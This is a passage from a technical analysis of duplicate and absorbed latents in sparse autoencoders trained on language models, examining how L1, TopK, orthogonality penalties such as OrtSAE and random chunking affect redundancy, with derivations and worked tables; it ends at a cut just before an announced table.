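This also falls as $\alpha$ rises, so the conclusion still holds, but the gain is smaller. In the paper's toy experiment, the general feature occurs on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. Full absorption lowers the average L1 norm from 0.300 to 0.271, whereas the original formula gives a drop to 0.250.

Unlike L1, L0 ignores how strongly a latent fires. An input with both features activates two latents until $\alpha$ reaches 1, when the general latent stops firing on it and the count drops to one. The L1 penalty therefore falls with every step towards absorption, while the L0 penalty falls only at the last step.

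Training produced only partial absorption when Chanin and colleagues made their toy data less regular. In one experiment, the strength of the general feature varied. With both features at strength 1, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general latent at 0.22. These values fit the unit-length formula at $\alpha \approx 0.78$, and their total is 1.49 instead of 2. A fixed decoder direction can only add the two features in a fixed ratio, so the general latent must supply the rest. In another experiment, where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the activations were 1.05 and 0.67, which means much less absorption.

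The effect also occurs in SAEs trained on real language models, with TopK as well as L1. The same paper found absorption in L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and in TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption was more frequent in larger dictionaries and at lower L0.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a broader rule that does not depend on how the data arose. In a dictionary that is optimal under L1, no latent fires only while another one is active. The result assumes an ideal encoder, which can give each input whatever activations minimise the loss. For two latents at an angle $\theta$, the underlying condition is that $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of

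$$\frac{z_2 - \bar{z}_2}{\bar{z}_2}$$

over the inputs where the first latent is off, with $\bar{z}_2$ the second latent's average activation. If the second latent never fires without the first, the expression equals −1 on all those inputs, and the condition holds only if the cosine is 1. By this calculation, exact copies are the one exception to the rule. The condition rules out a separate latent for a specific feature that always accompanies a general one, but it permits co-firing duplicates.

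Dorrell also finds that as a dictionary grows, its latents keep splitting the data more finely until each distinct direction in the data has its own latent. In Dorrell's tests, trained SAEs met the optimality conditions on their own training data but increasingly failed them on data that differed from it.

### Why exact copies gain nothing

Jin and colleagues treat splitting and absorption together in Lemma 4.1, which states that, at equal reconstruction quality, L1 and TopK both strictly favour them over a dictionary with separate perpendicular latents. The proof doesn't cover exact duplicates, so it doesn't explain duplicates in general.

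The lemma uses the same kind of pair as the absorption proof. Some inputs contain only a feature of strength $z_1$. Others also contain a perpendicular residual of strength $z_2$, meaning whatever else the second latent represents. When the second latent has taken over a share $\alpha$ of the feature on those inputs, the activations are

$$(1-\alpha)\,z_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$$

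where separate latents would have $z_1$ and $z_2$. (The paper's formula for the second latent's direction gives $\alpha$ the opposite meaning, but its text and activation table agree with the version here.) The L1 norm falls if

$$\alpha z_1 + z_2 > \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$$

With $z_1 = 4$, $z_2 = 3$ and $\alpha = 1$, the left side is 7 and the right side is 5. With $z_2 = 0$, both sides equal 4, so the strict inequality needs a non-zero residual. Jin and colleagues assume one on these inputs, so their lemma holds. However, they also say that $\alpha = 1$ covers a complete split into two latents with the same direction. Such a pair has no residual, and its L1 norm is no lower than that of a single latent.

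The TopK half of the proof has the same limit. It relies on the number of active latents falling from two to one, which can happen only if the residual required its own latent. With no residual, one latent is enough from the start. The count then rises to two if a second latent takes a partial share, and returns to one if it takes over completely. These cases are the co-firing and context-split rows of the cost table.

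How much L1 a complete takeover saves depends on the size of the residual, as a calculation from the same formula shows:

| Residual relative to feature, $z_2/z_1$ | Cosine between the two latents | L1 saved, as a share of $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 84% |
| 8 | 0.12 | 94% |

The reduction in the L1 penalty is largest when the decoder directions are least similar. The cosine in the last row is about the same as the cosine between Gemma's "short" latent and the direction for an initial S. L1 therefore pushes hardest towards overlaps that a search for similar directions would miss, and it has no effect on exact copies, which such a search finds most easily.

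The proof also assumes that reconstruction stays perfect. This requires the second latent's direction to fit every input, so the ratio of $z_1$ to $z_2$ must be constant. Suvorikova and colleagues state this assumption in their model of absorption, and the toy experiment with varying strength shows that absorption becomes partial when the ratio varies. Jin and colleagues propose reversing the preference with norms computed over a whole batch, which a later section examines.

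### Many latents on one curved feature

Some features may vary along several dimensions, rather than the single direction assumed so far. For example, a model might arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE can represent such a feature with a few latents or cover it with many similar ones. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath examine when covering a feature this way would use up latents that rarer features need.

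Their model treats training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. It assumes that each latent serves only one feature, that its decoder direction lies in the subspace of that feature, and that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. The total loss is then a sum over features:

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is its number of latents, and $L_i$ is the average loss on the feature when it occurs. According to the paper, absorption and overlapping features violate these assumptions.

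For an ordinary one-direction feature of strength 1, the loss is 1 with no latent and $\lambda$ with one latent. A second latent does not reduce it further. If there are more features than latents, the best allocation gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features and has no duplicates.

A circle is different because every added latent helps a little. The authors trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1, and the latents spread out around it, each firing on its own arc. A calculation with evenly spaced directions and exact reconstruction shows where the gain comes from:

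| Latents on the circle | Cosine between neighbours | Highest L1 norm of any point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 1.01 |

A point on the circle halfway between two latents' directions needs both latents, and their activations add up to more than 1. The excess shrinks as the directions get closer. With 24 latents, all would count as near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, although each marks a different position on the circle.

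Whether this crowds out other features depends on two rates. Suppose that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\mu)}$, and that the loss on each feature is proportional to $n^{-\nu}$ (the paper writes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for $\mu$ and $\nu$). The best allocation is then

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\nu)} \propto i^{-(1+\mu)/(1+\nu)}$$

If $\nu$ is larger than $\mu$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\nu$ is smaller, most new latents keep going to common features, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\nu)/(1+\mu)}$. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. A single curved feature can be enough to cause this slower growth. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved and $\nu$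 was far below $\mu$, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

The evidence that real SAEs behave this way is weak. The measured $\nu$ was about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which is low enough to cause the problem. But when the feature's strength also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss of both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The encoder probably explains the difference. It uses a threshold to confine a latent to an arc, which works well when all inputs are equally strong. When strength varies, a strong input far from the latent's direction can pass the threshold while a weak input exactly along that direction does not. The paper treats varying strength as the more realistic case, and this result as probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice.

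Their estimate of $\mu$ is also doubtful. In Gemma Scope SAEs, a latent's firing frequency falls with its rank as a power law with exponents between −0.57 and −0.74. From this, they infer that $\mu$ would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents matched features one to one. But in their model the exponent is $-(1+\mu)$, so the measured exponents would make $\mu$ negative and the harmful case impossible. They also estimate $\mu$ from the scaling laws of language models, which gives 0.07 or 0.34, but they call this estimate highly speculative.

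Decoder directions do not settle the question either. Each very close pair that the authors checked in Gemma Scope contained a dead latent, so the two latents were not both covering a curve when training ended. Many of the live latents in these pairs fire on single digits or letters, and the authors wonder whether the SAE had begun to cover a curved feature there. Close pairs are rare, so latents are unlikely to be crowding onto simple curves. This is weaker evidence against crowding on features with more dimensions, where the same number of latents would lie further apart.

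### Where gradient descent gets stuck

In the allocation model, an exact copy is wasteful whenever a feature lacks a latent, because the copy could represent that feature instead. Gradient descent cannot make this exchange in one step. Merging two copies doesn't lower the loss until the freed latent has learned something new.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study where training can get stuck. They assume that features are so sparse that hardly any input contains two of them, which reduces the loss to a sum of reconstruction errors for individual features. They then divide the possible encoder weights into regions within which each latent responds to a fixed set of features. Within a region, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder weights when the other set is fixed. The paper calls such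 a loss "piecewise biconvex". Training can stop at a partial minimum, where changing either set of weights alone cannot lower the loss within the region. Such a minimum is spurious if a better solution exists elsewhere.

Their simplest example has two features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and two latents, of which at most one can fire. The first latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, while the second is dead. The squared error is ½ for each feature and all gradients are zero, so the total loss stays at 1, although one latent per feature would bring it to 0.

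The paper proves that there are many such traps, one for every achievable pattern in which at least one latent responds to several features and each feature activates exactly one latent. The second condition rules out duplicates that fire together, because they are two latents responding to the same feature. The analysis also doesn't cover duplicates that split a feature's contexts between them, because it assumes that each feature always appears alone, so it has no contexts to split. The theorem applies to latents that mix features and to the latents left unused, which are dead. A further theorem shows that patterns resembling absorption are achievable when features form a hierarchy.

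In the theory, co-firing duplicates appear among the solutions with zero loss. The paper shows that when latents outnumber features, many different dictionaries reach zero loss, including one that represents every feature and has a few spare copies. No other dictionary has a lower loss, so this one is not a suboptimal solution where training gets stuck.

Gradient descent can still get stuck with duplicates when a feature is missing, as a variation on the example shows. Suppose that both latents have the decoder direction $(1, 0)$ and the encoder row $(0.5, -0.1)$, and that both may fire at once. On the first feature, each fires at 0.5 and the reconstruction is exact. On the second feature, both have a pre-activation of −0.1 and don't fire, so the loss is 1. No small change to the weights makes either latent fire on the second feature, and the first feature has no error to correct. Gradient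 descent therefore leaves both copies in place and the second feature unrepresented.

This trap depends heavily on features occurring alone. If the two features sometimes appear together, both copies are active while the second feature is missing from the reconstruction, and the error pulls their decoder directions towards the missing feature. Language-model SAEs typically use dozens of latents per input, so duplicates should usually be able to escape the trap this way.

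Tang and colleagues also tested resampling as a way to escape the traps they identified. Resampling gives dead latents, which no longer fire, new weights aimed at poorly reconstructed inputs. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 30,000 steps, with and without resampling. Resampling led to a lower final loss, as their theory predicts. However, it would not remove a pair of duplicates that both still fire, because it resets only dead latents.

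## What does a penalty on similar directions do to duplicates?

Ordinary training does little to keep decoder directions apart, so some researchers add an orthogonality penalty, a loss that grows with the cosine similarity between them. The blog post *Do sparse autoencoders find true features* (Till, 2024) proposed one to stop latents from learning combinations of features. A commenter tried the idea on an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at nearly the same L0. Others in the discussion suggested penalizing each latent only for its similarity to its closest neighbour. OrtSAE, a later and more developed method, also does this.

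### How OrtSAE computes the penalty

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, set out to reduce absorption and composition, and exact copies were not their main target. They start from a BatchTopK SAE and add one term to its loss. At each training step, they square every latent's nearest-neighbour cosine and average the squares. If every latent is compared with the whole dictionary, the penalty is

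$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j\neq i}\; d_i\cdot d_j\Big)^2$$

and the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.25$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual loss. To save computation, OrtSAE actually compares latents only within random chunks of the dictionary.

In a dictionary of four latents, where two are exact copies of each other and the other two each have a nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.3, the penalty is $(1 + 1 + 0.09 + 0.09)/4 = 0.545$, which adds about 0.14 to the loss. The penalty takes each latent's maximum cosine before squaring, so a cosine of −1 normally adds nothing. It therefore doesn't penalise the pairs of opposite latents that represent a quantity varying in both directions.

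The penalty uses decoder directions, which can overlap even when encoder rows don't, as an example from the comments on Till's post shows. Suppose two features have directions (0, 1) and (1, 0), and three latents stand for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". Their encoder rows can be (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), no two of which have a positive cosine. But their decoder directions must be (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), so the "both" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others, which a penalty on encoder rows would miss.

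### The push on a close pair

How strongly the penalty separates two latents depends on its gradient. Suppose two latents are at an angle $\theta$ and each is the other's nearest neighbour, so that each contributes $\cos^2\theta$ to the sum. The gradient of one such term with respect to $d_i$, with $d_i$ held at length 1, is

$$2\cos\theta\,\big(d_j - \cos\theta\, d_i\big)$$

The vector in brackets has length $\sin\theta$, so the gradient has size $2\sin\theta\cos\theta = \sin 2\theta$. Gradient descent rotates $d_i$ directly away from $d_j$, with these strengths:

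| Cosine | Angle | Size of the push, $\sin 2\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 82° | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.87 |
| 0.71 | 45° | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.28 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0° | 0 |

The push is strongest at a cosine of 0.71. That is the cosine between the general and specific latents in the toy case of full absorption, and between a "red square" latent and a "red" one, so the penalty suits the purpose Korznikov and colleagues designed it for. They square the cosine to penalize highly correlated latents more. The penalty does keep rising up to a cosine of 1, but the push weakens above 0.71, and a pair at 0.99 gets about the same push as a pair at 0.14.

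In *MMA Regularization*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) found this weakness near zero angle when they studied how to spread out the weight vectors of image-recognition networks. A penalty on the plain nearest-neighbour cosine has a gradient of size $\sin\theta$ for unit vectors. Training with this penalty had trouble converging when two vectors were very close, because the gradient was too small to overcome random fluctuations. They instead penalized the angle itself, which gives a gradient of constant size. In the first layer of one network, 495 similarities between filters exceeded 0.2 without a penalty, 120 with a standard orthogonality penalty and none with the angle penalty. They did not test the squared cosine that OrtSAE uses. Near zero angle, its gradient is twice that of the plain cosine, but it also shrinks to zero as the angle does.

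The penalty is at its maximum for exact copies, so its gradient is zero and it can't separate them on its own. This equilibrium is unstable, so any small separation grows. If the penalty alone moved the pair, $\tan\theta$ would grow exponentially, and the cosine would take about as long to fall from 0.999 to 0.99 as from 0.99 to 0.9.

The penalty can't separate two identical directions until some other gradient makes them differ. If two latents also share the same encoder row and bias, every term in the loss gives them the same gradient, so they stay identical. Random initialization makes exact copies unlikely, so near copies are the realistic case. Context-split duplicates get their gradients from different inputs, and the errors on those inputs will usually pull their directions slightly apart. Co-firing duplicates get their gradients from the same errors, so the penalty probably takes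 longer to separate them.

### Separation without merging

OrtSAE's penalty doesn't include activations, so moving all of the duplicates' activation to one latent, as a merge would, doesn't lower it. For example, if two copies share a feature of strength 4, the penalty is the same whether they fire at 2 and 2 or at 4 and 0. Training can lower the penalty only by changing a latent's direction.

For co-firing duplicates, this can produce two quite different results. Let $d$ be the feature's direction and $e$ any unit vector perpendicular to it. The penalty column counts only the overlap within the pair:

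| Arrangement | Decoder directions | Activations | Squared error | L1 | L0 | Penalty per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | $d$ and $d$ | 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Spread apart | $(d+e)/\sqrt2$ and $(d-e)/\sqrt2$ | 2.83 and 2.83 | 0 | 5.66 | 2 | 0 |
| Merged | $d$ and $e$ | 4 and 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the components along $e$ cancel and the reconstruction is still exact. The two latents are now perpendicular, so a search for similar directions would not find them. But both still fire for the same feature, and neither points along it.

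An L1 penalty would favour the merged arrangement, according to a calculation from the same setup. If the angle between two latents is fixed and the feature lies between them, the L1 norm is highest when the feature is exactly in the middle. The norm falls as either latent rotates towards the feature and the other fires less. L1 cannot merge exact copies, but it can help to merge copies that another penalty has pushed apart. OrtSAE builds on BatchTopK, which provides no gradient towards merging, although BatchTopK's cutoff can still remove the weaker latent.

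Duplicates that split a feature by context are harder to merge. Suppose one latent handles the feature in context A, the other handles it in context B, and the penalty turns the second latent's direction away from the feature's. Reconstruction on B gets worse, and the first latent could fix this by firing there. But a latent that is off on an input gets no gradient from that input, so the reconstruction loss cannot train the first latent to take over B unless it already fires there at least occasionally.

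Without a takeover, the penalty and the reconstruction loss reach a compromise. Let $E$ be the feature's squared strength averaged over all inputs, and suppose that both latents tilt equally away from the feature in opposite directions, each firing at the strength that reconstructs it best. The part of the loss that depends on their angle is

$$E\sin^2(\theta/2) + \frac{2\gamma}{m}\cos^2\theta$$

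This is lowest when

$$\cos\theta = \frac{mE}{8\gamma}$$

or at a cosine of 1 if the right-hand side exceeds 1. Exact copies of a strong or common feature can therefore stay where they are, because tilting them would cost too much reconstruction. With half as much energy as the threshold for staying together, the cosine settles at 0.5, and each latent points 30° away from the feature. The threshold also depends on the scale of the activation vectors, so $\gamma$ alone does not determine which duplicates separate.

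Absorption can leave the general latent unable to take over in the same way. As the penalty removes the general direction from the specific latent, the general latent has to fire again on inputs with both features. It can learn to if absorption is partial, because it still fires on those inputs, but it gets no gradient on them if absorption is complete. OrtSAE applies its penalty during training, when much of the absorption may still be partial, and reduces absorption in tests on language models.

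### Where the displaced latent ends up

The best outcome is that the displaced latent comes to represent a feature the dictionary lacked. If the latent still fires on inputs whose reconstruction is missing part of the activation vector, training to reduce the error moves its direction towards the missing part. Its encoder row then adjusts so that the latent fires when that part is present.

Korznikov and colleagues give examples that are consistent with this. They approximated latents from a BatchTopK SAE as sums of OrtSAE latents, keeping only approximations with a cosine similarity above 0.95. A BatchTopK latent that fired only on "Queen" was close to a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for that token and one for titles and royalty. A latent for "jaw" was close to a sum of three, for the token, the mouth and the letters "aw". These are selected examples of composite latents splitting into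 simpler ones, so they don't show how often a duplicate latent learns a different feature.

A broader count, of latents unique to one SAE, is harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues call a latent unique if its cosine with every latent in the other SAE is below 0.2. They found that 9% of OrtSAE latents were unique, compared with 1.5% of BatchTopK latents. Some of OrtSAE's extra unique latents may represent features that BatchTopK missed. But a random direction would also count as unique, since its closest match among 65,536 random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.09. The count therefore doesn't show how many of the extra latents represent new features and how many the penalty has pushed in meaningless directions.

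The displaced latent may also keep a distorted direction, as in the spread-apart arrangement and the compromise for context-split duplicates. It still fires and helps the reconstruction, but its decoder direction mixes the feature with something unrelated. Using that direction to strengthen the feature in the model would also add the unrelated part.

If the latent is not useful in its new position, it can die, but its decoder direction still counts in the penalty. A commenter on Till's post pointed out that a rarely active latent could therefore block a useful one with a similar direction if training did not allow the inactive latent to move. OrtSAE's gradient reaches both latents, so it can move either one. A dead latent should move more easily because it has no activation to preserve, although the auxiliary loss may pull it elsewhere.

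### Overlap that depends on firing

OrtSAE's penalty is the same for a pair of latents that fire together on every input and a pair that never do. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that cosine alone gives an incomplete picture for this reason. They define the effective interference between two latents as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i\cdot d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

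which is the cosine multiplied by how often the latents fire together and by the average product of their activations when they do. In the earlier example with inputs A and B, the co-firing duplicates score $1 \times 4 = 4$, while the context-split pair scores 0. If the aim is to find latents that interact in the reconstruction, a score of 0 is correct. For finding duplicates, it is a drawback, because the measure misses every context-split pair. OrtSAE's indifference to firing is an advantage here.

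The penalty's disadvantage is that it applies to rare and common latents alike. Jin and colleagues argue that a strong push can drive a new or rare latent away from a valid direction before the latent has stabilized, so they scale the push by the latents' activations. The compromise formula supports their concern, because the reconstruction loss constrains the direction only weakly when $E$ is small.

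They also object that OrtSAE addresses absorption only indirectly, because its penalty does not act on the encoder. A separate encoder also makes co-firing duplicates possible. If each encoder row had to equal its decoder direction, two latents with the same direction $d$ would both fire at 4 on a feature of strength 4, and the reconstruction would be $8d$ instead of $4d$. Costa and Tolooshams show that in SAEs with this constraint and no bias, latents that fire together tend to have perpendicular directions.

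### Penalizing every pair

Instead of considering only the nearest neighbour, a penalty can add up the overlap between all pairs. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use the loss

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2} + \lambda\sum_{i<j}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and $10^{-4}$. At each step they compute the penalty on 1,024 randomly chosen latents. Every pair is equally likely to be drawn, so on average the gradient points the same way as for the full sum.

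For a single pair, the push again has size $\sin 2\theta$, but here pushes from the rest of the dictionary can cancel it. If four latents lie in a plane, two along (1, 0) and two along (0, 1), the sum is 2, because each pair of copies contributes 1. If the four directions are at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, four pairs contribute 0.5 each and the sum is again 2. OrtSAE's penalty is 1 for the copies and 0.5 for the spread-out directions, so only OrtSAE's version is lower without the duplicates.

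The same happens in any number of dimensions. Miller and colleagues cite the Welch bound, which for $m$ unit vectors in $n$ dimensions implies

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{1}{n}$$

A dictionary with two copies of each of $n$ perpendicular directions has $m = 2n$ latents. Each latent contributes 1 for itself and 1 for its copy, so the total is $4n$, and dividing by $(2n)^2$ gives $1/n$. This is the lowest possible all-pairs penalty, even though every latent has a duplicate. Real dictionaries may be far from this arrangement, and the penalty can still separate copies in them, but a lower penalty doesn't imply fewer duplicates. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that orthogonality penalties can group vectors closer together when the vectors outnumber the dimensions. Because the penalty squares each similarity, it also penalizes opposite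 directions as much as identical ones.

Miller and colleagues instead wanted to change one concept in a model without disturbing others. They fine-tuned an existing SAE with the penalty, froze its decoder, and then trained Gemma 2 2B with it in place. When they swapped one latent for a first name with another, the intended name appeared in about 74.9% of outputs at the strongest penalty and 62.2% without it. The latents they report kept their meanings at every penalty strength, so the penalty seems to have shifted the latents' directions without reassigning them to other concepts. Because the language model also adapted to the new decoder, the result does not show that the directions moved closer to the model's original features.

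### Penalizing encoder and decoder together

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, apply a penalty that also reaches the encoder. In their SAE, each general latent, such as one for dogs, has a small SAE attached for specific cases such as breeds. They penalize the general latents with

$$\frac{1}{m^2-m}\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot d_j)^2}$$

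where $w_i$ is the encoder row of latent $i$ and $m$ here is the number of general latents. The product $w_i\cdot d_j$ is how strongly latent $i$ responds to the direction that latent $j$ adds. The penalty is meant to discourage redundancy, for example several latents for "dog".

This penalty applies to both kinds of duplicate. In the earlier examples, the co-firing pair has two products of 0.5, and the context-split pair has two products of 1. But the penalty does not favour a merge while the decoder directions are identical. If two co-firing copies have encoder rows $q\,d$ and $(1-q)\,d$, the sum of squares is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is lowest when they share the feature equally. As with OrtSAE, the directions have to separate before one latent can take over without a penalty.

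Muchane and colleagues are unsure whether the penalty achieves its purpose. They compared examples from SAEs trained on Gemma's output vocabulary vectors with and without it, and saw no obvious gain in interpretability. They kept the penalty because it reduced the number of dead latents.

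## What do random permutation and chunking change?

OrtSAE's penalty depends on each latent's nearest neighbour. Finding it exactly would require comparing every decoder direction with every other one, which in a large dictionary takes more computation than the rest of the training step. OrtSAE therefore shuffles the latents, splits them into chunks and compares them only within each chunk. Jin and colleagues use the same procedure for their cross-sample penalty. Chunking reduces the computation, and reshuffling keeps any pair of latents from going unpenalized for long.

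### The procedure

Each evaluation of the penalty has four steps:

1. Put the latents' index numbers in a random order.
2. Cut the list into chunks of equal size.
3. For each latent, find the most similar decoder direction in the same chunk.
4. Compute the penalty from these neighbours and add it to the loss.

Each evaluation of the penalty uses a new random order of the decoder directions. The only change to OrtSAE's formula is that the maximum runs over the latent's own chunk instead of the whole dictionary. The shuffle changes the order only for the penalty calculation, so it doesn't affect the reconstruction.

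If eight latents are split into two chunks of four, and latents 2 and 7 are duplicates, one shuffle might give the chunks {5, 2, 8, 1} and {7, 3, 6, 4}. The duplicates are in different chunks, so the penalty pushes latent 2 away from whichever of 5, 8 and 1 is most similar to it. The next shuffle might give {6, 2, 3, 7} and {1, 4, 8, 5}, and the penalty now acts on the duplicates because they share a chunk.

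Korznikov and colleagues also tried computing the penalty only at every fifth training step, with its weight raised fivefold from the usual 0.25 to 1.25 so that the average stayed the same. Results stayed within 1–2% of the original version. Jin and colleagues adopted this schedule for their own method and for the OrtSAE models they trained as a comparison.

### What chunking saves

Both groups trained SAEs with 65,536 latents, split into eight chunks of 8,192. A full comparison takes $65{,}536^2$, or about 4.3 billion, cosines. Comparing latents only within their chunks takes $8 \times 8{,}192^2$, or about 0.54 billion. Both totals count each pair twice and each latent with itself, as a matrix product does. In 32-bit numbers, the full table of cosines would fill 17 gigabytes, and the table for one chunk fills 0.27 gigabytes.

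Computing the cosine between two decoder directions takes as much arithmetic as computing one latent's response to one input, since both are dot products of the same length. With batches of 2,048 inputs, the encoder computes about 134 million such products per step. By this calculation, a full comparison of the decoder directions would take 32 times as much arithmetic as running the encoder, and splitting them into eight chunks reduces this to four times. Evaluating the chunked penalty only every fifth step lowers the average to 0.8 times.

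Korznikov and colleagues report that training took 325 minutes for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, 361 minutes for OrtSAE with eight chunks and the five-step schedule, and 340 minutes with 64 chunks. Going from eight chunks to 64 cut the number of cosine similarities by a factor of eight but reduced the extra time only from 36 minutes to 15, so part of the overhead does not depend on chunk size.

The computation for one evaluation grows linearly with the number of latents, because the chunk size stays at 8,192 as the dictionary grows. But a larger dictionary has more chunks, so any two latents share a chunk less often. An SAE with about a million latents would have 128 chunks, and any two latents would be in the same chunk less than 1% of the time.

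### How often two latents meet

Two latents meet when a shuffle puts them in the same chunk. Once one latent has its place, 8,191 of the remaining 65,535 places are in its chunk, so the probability of a meeting is

$$p = \frac{8{,}191}{65{,}535} \approx 0.125$$

The probability that a pair of latents has never shared a chunk after $t$ evaluations is $(1-p)^t$, which drops below 1% at $t = 35$. With one evaluation every five steps, that takes 175 training steps, or about 360,000 tokens. After 161 evaluations, the expected number of pairs that have never shared a chunk is below one, out of 2.1 billion in the dictionary.

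Korznikov et al. and Jin et al. both trained on 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048, or about 244,000 steps. One evaluation every five steps gives about 48,800 evaluations, in which a given pair of latents would share a chunk about 6,100 times on average. This count would vary little between pairs, with 95% falling within about 150 of the average.

Jin and colleagues argue, without giving numbers, that the penalty stays effective because redundant pairs are rare and their chance of landing in the same chunk builds up quickly under reshuffling. The calculation supports the second reason. The rarity of redundant pairs doesn't affect this chance, which is the same for a given pair however many other duplicates there are. The penalty can work because a pair shares a chunk thousands of times. Sharing one once would have little effect, since a single gradient step barely moves a direction.

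### What would happen without reshuffling

If training shuffled the latents once and then kept the same chunks throughout, the compute per evaluation and the total number of comparisons would stay the same. However, the same one eighth of all pairs would be compared at each of the 48,800 evaluations. The other seven eighths would never be compared, so duplicates in different chunks would go unpenalized throughout training.

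With fixed chunks, the penalty could miss even extreme redundancy. If a dictionary contained eight copies of the same 8,192 directions, with one full set in each chunk, the penalty would be the same as for a single set. With reshuffling, at least one of a latent's seven copies would land in its chunk about 61% of the time, so the average penalty would be at least 0.6 out of a maximum of 1.

Groups of duplicates are easier to catch than pairs. With four duplicates, the probability that all of them land in different chunks is

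$$\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{6}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8} \approx 0.41$$

so at least two meet in 59% of evaluations. After six evaluations, the chance that no two of them have ever met is below 1%. With fixed chunks, the same 41% would be the chance that the whole group escapes for good.

Each latent in the group has a $1 - (7/8)^3$, or about 33%, chance of sharing its chunk with at least one of its three copies. The chance is 12.5% for a latent with one copy and 87% for a latent with 15. Full comparison would penalize all of these latents at every evaluation, so chunking weakens the penalty most for isolated pairs and least for large clusters.

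### How chunk size changes the penalty

Smaller chunks have two effects on a duplicate pair. The two latents meet less often, and when they are apart the penalty acts on neighbours that are less similar. A calculation for a latent with one near copy, at a cosine of 0.9, shows both. It assumes that all other directions are random, in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors:

| Chunks | Chance that the copy is in the chunk | Typical nearest cosine when it is not | Average penalty on the latent |
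|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 0.017 |

The dictionary is the same in every row, so a chunked penalty is a poor measure of overlap in a dictionary. To measure overlap, researchers need to compute nearest-neighbour cosines over the full dictionary.

For an isolated pair, splitting the dictionary into eight chunks has roughly the same effect on average as dividing the penalty's weight $\gamma$ by eight. In the earlier balance between the penalty and reconstruction loss, context-split duplicates had a cosine of $mE/(8\gamma)$, where $E$ is the feature's average squared strength. With eight chunks, this becomes $mE/\gamma$, so exact copies can stay identical at an eighth of the $E$ they would need if all latents were compared.

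These averages are exact only for plain gradient descent. Both groups used versions of the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients by their recent size, so rare large gradients may move a direction by a different amount than frequent small ones. In the five-step experiment, concentrating the same average weight into a fifth of the steps barely changed the results, which suggests that the difference is small in practice.

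Chunking also changes which neighbours count. If a latent's most similar neighbour is in another chunk, the penalty uses the second most similar, or the third if that one is elsewhere too. With $K$ chunks and $p \approx 1/K$, the average penalty on latent $i$ is approximately

$$\sum_{r\geq 1} p\,(1-p)^{r-1}\,c_{i,r}^2$$

where $c_{i,r}$ is the cosine between latent $i$ and its $r$-th most similar neighbour. The average rank of the neighbour found is $K$. With eight chunks, the penalty acts on average on a latent's eighth most similar neighbour, and with 64 chunks on its 64th.

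If each chunk held only two latents, each latent would be compared with one random partner, and the average penalty would be the mean squared cosine over all pairs. As shown earlier, this all-pairs penalty can be at its minimum even when every latent has a copy. In the earlier example of four latents in a plane, OrtSAE's full penalty was twice as high for two pairs of copies as for evenly spread directions. With chunks of two, the average penalty is 1/3 for both, so it no longer favors a dictionary without duplicates. Chunks of 8,192 latents are very far from this case, but any reduction in chunk size moves the penalty closer to it.

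### OrtSAE with 4 to 64 chunks

Korznikov and colleagues tested five chunk counts on SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70. The following figures, all calculated, describe what a pair of latents goes through in each setting on the five-step schedule:

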